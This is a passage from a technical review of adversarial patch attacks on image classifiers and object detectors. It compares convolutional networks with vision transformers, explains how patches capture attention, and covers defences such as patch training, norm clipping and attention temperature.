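Against the convolutional network, however, a patch can avoid nearly all detection without losing strength. With $\lambda = 1{,}000$, patches fooled the network on 34% of CIFAR-10 images, slightly more than the ordinary patch did, and the check flagged only 8%. But the networks differ in more than their use of capsules. The basic capsule network classified only 68% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 81% for the convolutional one.

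Deng and colleagues conclude that the check remains partly effective against defence-aware patches, whereas similar checks usually fail against defence-aware faint perturbations. That conclusion is fair, but adding a verification step to a convolutional network stopped few defence-aware attacks on anything harder than digits, so the results don't support the idea that patches work only because networks lack such a step.

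### Training a network to discount patches

If the weakness lies in the architecture, different training shouldn't remove it. Yu and colleagues tested a method known as defence against occlusion attacks, which trains a network on images with simulated adversarial patches and their correct labels. They used a ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10 and optimised new patches against each defended version. These are the results for Brown and colleagues' attack:

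| Defence | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.1% | 28.1% |
| Training on patches | 93.4% | 46.9% |
| Norm clipping | 92.7% | 54.7% |
| Both | 91.9% | 68.0% |

Training recovered 18.8 points without any change to the layers and lowered clean accuracy by less than one point. The network could therefore discount at least some patches, but it had not learned to do so from ordinary training.

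The trained network was still far less accurate under attack than on clean images. Yu and colleagues attribute some of the remaining loss to differences between the simulated patches and the real attack. Long feature vectors also still caused errors, since adding clipping to the trained network gained another 21.1 points. The two methods seem to stop largely different errors. Training alone gained 18.8 points and clipping alone gained 26.6, while using both gained 39.9, not much less than the sum.

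It's also unclear whether the network learned to require support from the rest of the image or merely to recognise the look of a simulated patch, much as Nguyen and colleagues' retrained AlexNet seems to have learned the style of their fooling images. Testing it on patches with a different style or shape from those used in training would help to show which.

#### Larger datasets

Training on patches takes a lot of computation because the patches have to be optimised again as the network changes. Yu and colleagues (2021) made their comparison on CIFAR-10 because, they wrote, nobody had yet shown such training to be feasible on ImageNet. *ImageNet-Patch* (Pintor, Angioni and colleagues, 2023) offers a dataset for testing robustness to patches at ImageNet scale. Ready-made patches reduce the computation needed to compare networks, but they aren't re-optimised against a new defence, so a good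 score doesn't rule out a stronger attack.

Training against faint perturbations is no substitute, since Zhang and colleagues' patches still often fooled a ResNet-50 trained that way.

Less obvious training choices can matter too. In *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?*, Gu, Tresp and Qin (2021) varied how a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 rescaled its weights and activations. With weight standardisation, which rescales the filters, a single small patch fooled the network on 51.3% of images. Adding group normalisation, which rescales activations within groups of features, raised this to 71.1%. Clean accuracy was almost identical, at 93.6% and 93.8%. Two networks with the same convolutions can thus differ in vulnerability by about 20 percentage points, so architectures are hard to compare unless their training is matched.

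### Attention as a possible check

The central operation of a vision transformer is attention, which, unlike global average pooling, weights each position by its content. If the lack of a check on meaning were specific to convolutional networks, attention might supply that check by giving little weight to regions that don't fit the rest of the image.

A vision transformer divides the image into a grid of squares, typically 16 × 16 pixels, and converts each square into a vector called a token. A 224 × 224 pixel image gives 196 tokens. Many of these networks add a class token, which collects information from the others and determines the predicted class.

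In each attention layer, every token produces three vectors: a query, a key and a value. The query of token $i$ and the key of token $j$ determine how much weight $i$ gives to $j$:

$$z_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{z_{ij}}}{\sum_{j'} e^{z_{ij'}}}$$

Here $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors. The output for token $i$ is the weighted average of the values, $\sum_j \alpha_{ij} v_j$. Each layer of a real transformer does this several times in parallel, in units called attention heads.

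Attention weights always add up to one, but a single token can take almost all of the weight. If one key's $z$ is 9.9 higher than that of 195 others, which are all equal, that key receives 99% of the weight. Average pooling in ResNet-50 gives each position about 2%. So although attention could discount a patch, a patch in a transformer can also increase both its contribution and the weight that contribution receives.

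#### Damaged squares and optimised squares

Gu and colleagues compared transformers and convolutional networks of similar size, which they trained with the same settings. They paired DeiT-small, a vision transformer, with ResNet-50, and DeiT-tiny with ResNet-18. The two models in each pair had similar accuracy on clean ImageNet photographs.

One test applied 15 kinds of ordinary corruption, at the highest severity, to randomly chosen squares. Another optimised one to four squares to cause any wrong answer, with a separate optimisation for each photograph. The table gives the share of previously correct images that each network then got wrong.

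| Altered squares, out of 196 | ResNet-50 | DeiT-small |
|---|---|---|
| 32 corrupted | 3.7% | 1.8% |
| 96 corrupted | 18.2% | 7.4% |
| 160 corrupted | 43.4% | 22.1% |
| 1 adversarial | 30.6% | 61.5% |
| 2 adversarial | 59.3% | 95.4% |
| 4 adversarial | 87.2% | 100% |

The transformer made about half as many errors as ResNet-50 on the corrupted images, but twice as many with one adversarial square. Heat maps of its attention are consistent with this. The transformer gave little weight to corrupted squares, even those on the main object, but an adversarial square attracted its attention. ResNet-50 treated corrupted squares much like any others.

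The clearest evidence on whether a network can discount unsupported content comes from a vision transformer, which learns to do so from ordinary training, with no separate verification step. This works against accidental damage but fails when someone optimises the content against the network. A patch therefore doesn't succeed just because it is meaningless, since a badly corrupted square may be just as hard to recognise.

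The transformer was also more vulnerable in several variations of the attack. When the attacker had to produce a chosen class with one square, the attack succeeded 24.9% of the time against DeiT-small and 7.4% against ResNet-50. When Gu and colleagues changed one square only faintly, they fooled DeiT-tiny on 11.2% of images and ResNet-18 on 2.9%. An attacker can therefore sometimes mislead a transformer without strong colours, though most of these faint attacks failed.

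#### Whether attention is the cause

Tests of two other designs suggest that attention causes the extra vulnerability. MLP-Mixer divides the image into the same kind of squares but has no attention, and one adversarial square fooled it on 31.4% of images, about as often as it fooled ResNet-50. Swin Transformer, which limits attention to local windows and shifts them between layers, was about as robust as the convolutional networks. Gu and colleagues suggest that with these windows, a single square cannot easily capture attention across the whole image.

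They also measured how sensitive each network's output was to pixels in the adversarial square. The square covers about 0.5% of the image and accounted for 0.55% of the total gradient towards the wrong class in ResNet-50 and 2.21% in DeiT-small. This fits the attention maps, but gradients don't measure how much the square contributes to the current score, and Karmon and colleagues' adjustments to patched images have the same limitation.

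The most direct test was to prevent any one token from taking too much weight. Gu and colleagues did this by dividing every $z_{ij}$ by a temperature $T$ greater than one before the softmax. With $T = 2$, the lead of 9.9 in the earlier example becomes 4.95, and the token's share of the weight drops from 99% to about 42%. They report that this made the transformer more robust at the temperatures they tried and rarely reduced clean accuracy. The change barely helped Swin, as expected if Swin already prevents one square from dominating.

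Smoothing cannot stop an attacker who can double the lead. Like a single layer of norm clipping, it raises the strength an attack needs without setting a fixed limit.

#### Alignment with the grid

*Random Position Adversarial Patch for Vision Transformers* (2023) notes that earlier patches for transformers had to line up exactly with the grid of squares to work. When Gu and colleagues moved finished patches for DeiT-tiny sideways by one pixel, the patches fooled the network on only 2.5% of images. When they moved them by 16 pixels, onto the next square, the rate was 29.2%.

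The one-pixel result shows how specialised the finished patch was, but it doesn't measure the network's safety. When the researchers placed patches of the same size at random positions that could overlap several squares, DeiT-small's error rate fell from 61.5% to 47.9%, still above ResNet-50's. Printed patches cannot rely on alignment with the grid, yet Yuan and Zhang's often fooled a vision transformer, perhaps because optimising over many views favours patterns that don't depend on it.

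### Drawing attention to the patch

Some early studies found transformers more robust than convolutional networks. According to *Patch-Fool* (2022), many researchers thought this was because transformers use relationships across the whole image and so are less affected by local changes. In its experiments, transformers were less robust than convolutional networks against an attack on attention. The results also indicated that the ranking depends on how many pixels the attacker changes within each square and how strongly.

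*Give Me Your Attention* (Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues, 2022) identifies a reason why standard attacks could make transformers look more robust than they are. Changing a token affects the output through both the token's value and the attention weights. In trained transformers, the gradient through the attention weights was typically about a twentieth of the gradient through the values. An optimiser that follows the total gradient therefore mostly changes the patch's values and does little to increase its attention weights.

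To correct this, they gave the attacker a second objective. If $k_p$ is the key of the token under the patch, the attack also maximises its average match with all $n$ queries:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} \frac{q_i \cdot k_p}{\sqrt{d}}$$

This score comes before the softmax, so it still provides a useful gradient when the attention weights barely change. A variant uses only the class token's query. Lovisotto and colleagues applied the objective to all layers and heads, giving more weight to those where it was already succeeding.

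They placed a 16 × 16 patch in the top-left corner of 1,000 ImageNet photographs and optimised it separately for each one. The table shows accuracy under the standard attack and under the variant aimed at the class token. The networks marked "384" take larger images, so the patch covers 0.17% of the picture instead of 0.5%.

| Network | Clean | Standard attack | Attack on attention |
|---|---|---|---|
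| ResNet-50 | 80.6% | 49.0% | Not applicable |
| ViT-B | 85.0% | 3.1% | 0.1% |
| ViT-B, 384 | 86.4% | 13.2% | 1.9% |
| DeiT-B | 82.0% | 16.8% | 13.1% |
| DeiT-B, 384 | 82.0% | 41.7% | 40.6% |

A strong standard attack made all of these transformers less accurate than ResNet-50. The attack on attention reduced ViT-B's accuracy almost to zero but had only a small effect on DeiT-B.

The corner position favours ResNet-50. Gu and colleagues found that patches near the centre did more damage to convolutional networks, even when the main object was in a corner, while position made little difference to transformers. Lovisotto and colleagues acknowledge that a central patch might affect a convolutional network more. Their networks also differ in training, so Gu and colleagues' matched pairs are a fairer comparison. The ranking is the same in both studies, though.

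#### A learned weakness

Lovisotto and colleagues also examined what lets one key attract nearly every query. They simulated an attention layer with random inputs and measured how much an attacker had to change one token for it to receive at least 99% of the attention weight from more than 95% of the queries. A smaller change was enough when the vectors were longer, the layer's weights were larger, or the inputs averaged far from zero.

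The last condition separates queries and keys into two distant clusters. All the queries then lie in roughly the same direction from the keys, so moving one key in that direction makes it the best match for every query.

The architecture makes the attack possible, but the weights learned from ordinary images make it much easier. The largest singular value of a layer's query and key weights measures how strongly they can amplify a change in a token. In the first layer, it was 0.8 with random weights, 61 in the trained ViT-B and 175 in the trained DeiT-B. It was smaller in later layers but still well above its initial value.

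#### Transformers that detect objects

A patch that redirects attention can make an object detector miss objects far from the patch. DETR passes the output of a convolutional network to a transformer, which predicts the boxes. Lovisotto and colleagues attacked it with a patch of 64 × 64 pixels, less than 0.64% of the image, and excluded boxes that mostly overlapped the patch.

In the most fragile version, mean average precision fell from 54.4 to 31.8 under a standard attack and to 2.1 when the attack also targeted attention. The detector still missed almost everything, again scoring 2.1, when the researchers optimised only attention in the first transformer layer, without reference to any class or object. A second version, with a smaller convolutional part, scored 53.0 on clean images and 21.0 under the combined attack.

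Lovisotto and colleagues suspect that large activations from the convolutional network make the point where it feeds into the transformer especially fragile, but they didn't test this separately. If they are right, large activations can give a patch power over attention as well as over an average.

In Zheng and colleagues' 2025 benchmark, the detector with the lowest average precision for detecting people when attacked also used a transformer. This detector, DDETR, scored 4.6, and two convolutional detectors, CenterNet and SSD, did only somewhat better at 14.7 and 16.6. Each detector was tested on patches made specifically for it, and the detectors differ in many ways, so these results don't show that attention caused DDETR's low score. The best defence for DDETR raised its average score to 66.9.

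### Newer defences for transformers

Recent work on transformers treats captured attention as an established problem. *STRAP-ViT* (2026) describes an adversarial patch as a pattern that increases attention to its own token and so steers the class token. Its defence isolates suspicious tokens and randomly transforms them. *Filtered-ViT* (2025) addresses scenes with several adversarial patches, and *Vision Transformers* (2025) addresses realistic-looking patches.

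Another approach is to spread attention more evenly from the start. *PatchGuard*, a 2025 anomaly detection paper unrelated to the 2020 masking defence of the same name, argues that a token that attends to many others is harder to manipulate than one that relies on a few. The paper divided brain scans into five groups by how widely a transformer spread its attention. In the groups with wider attention, an attack did less damage to the network's ability to locate abnormalities.

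That experiment perturbed the whole image instead of using patches, and the groups of scans may have differed in other ways. The paper's argument is consistent with Gu and colleagues' temperature test, in which more even weights made patches less effective. It is also compatible with the robustness of Swin, whose tokens can attend only to a local window. Swin limits how far one token's influence extends in each layer, while a higher temperature limits how much weight a token receives. Either restriction makes it harder for a single patch to determine the whole result, without requiring the network to judge what the patch means.
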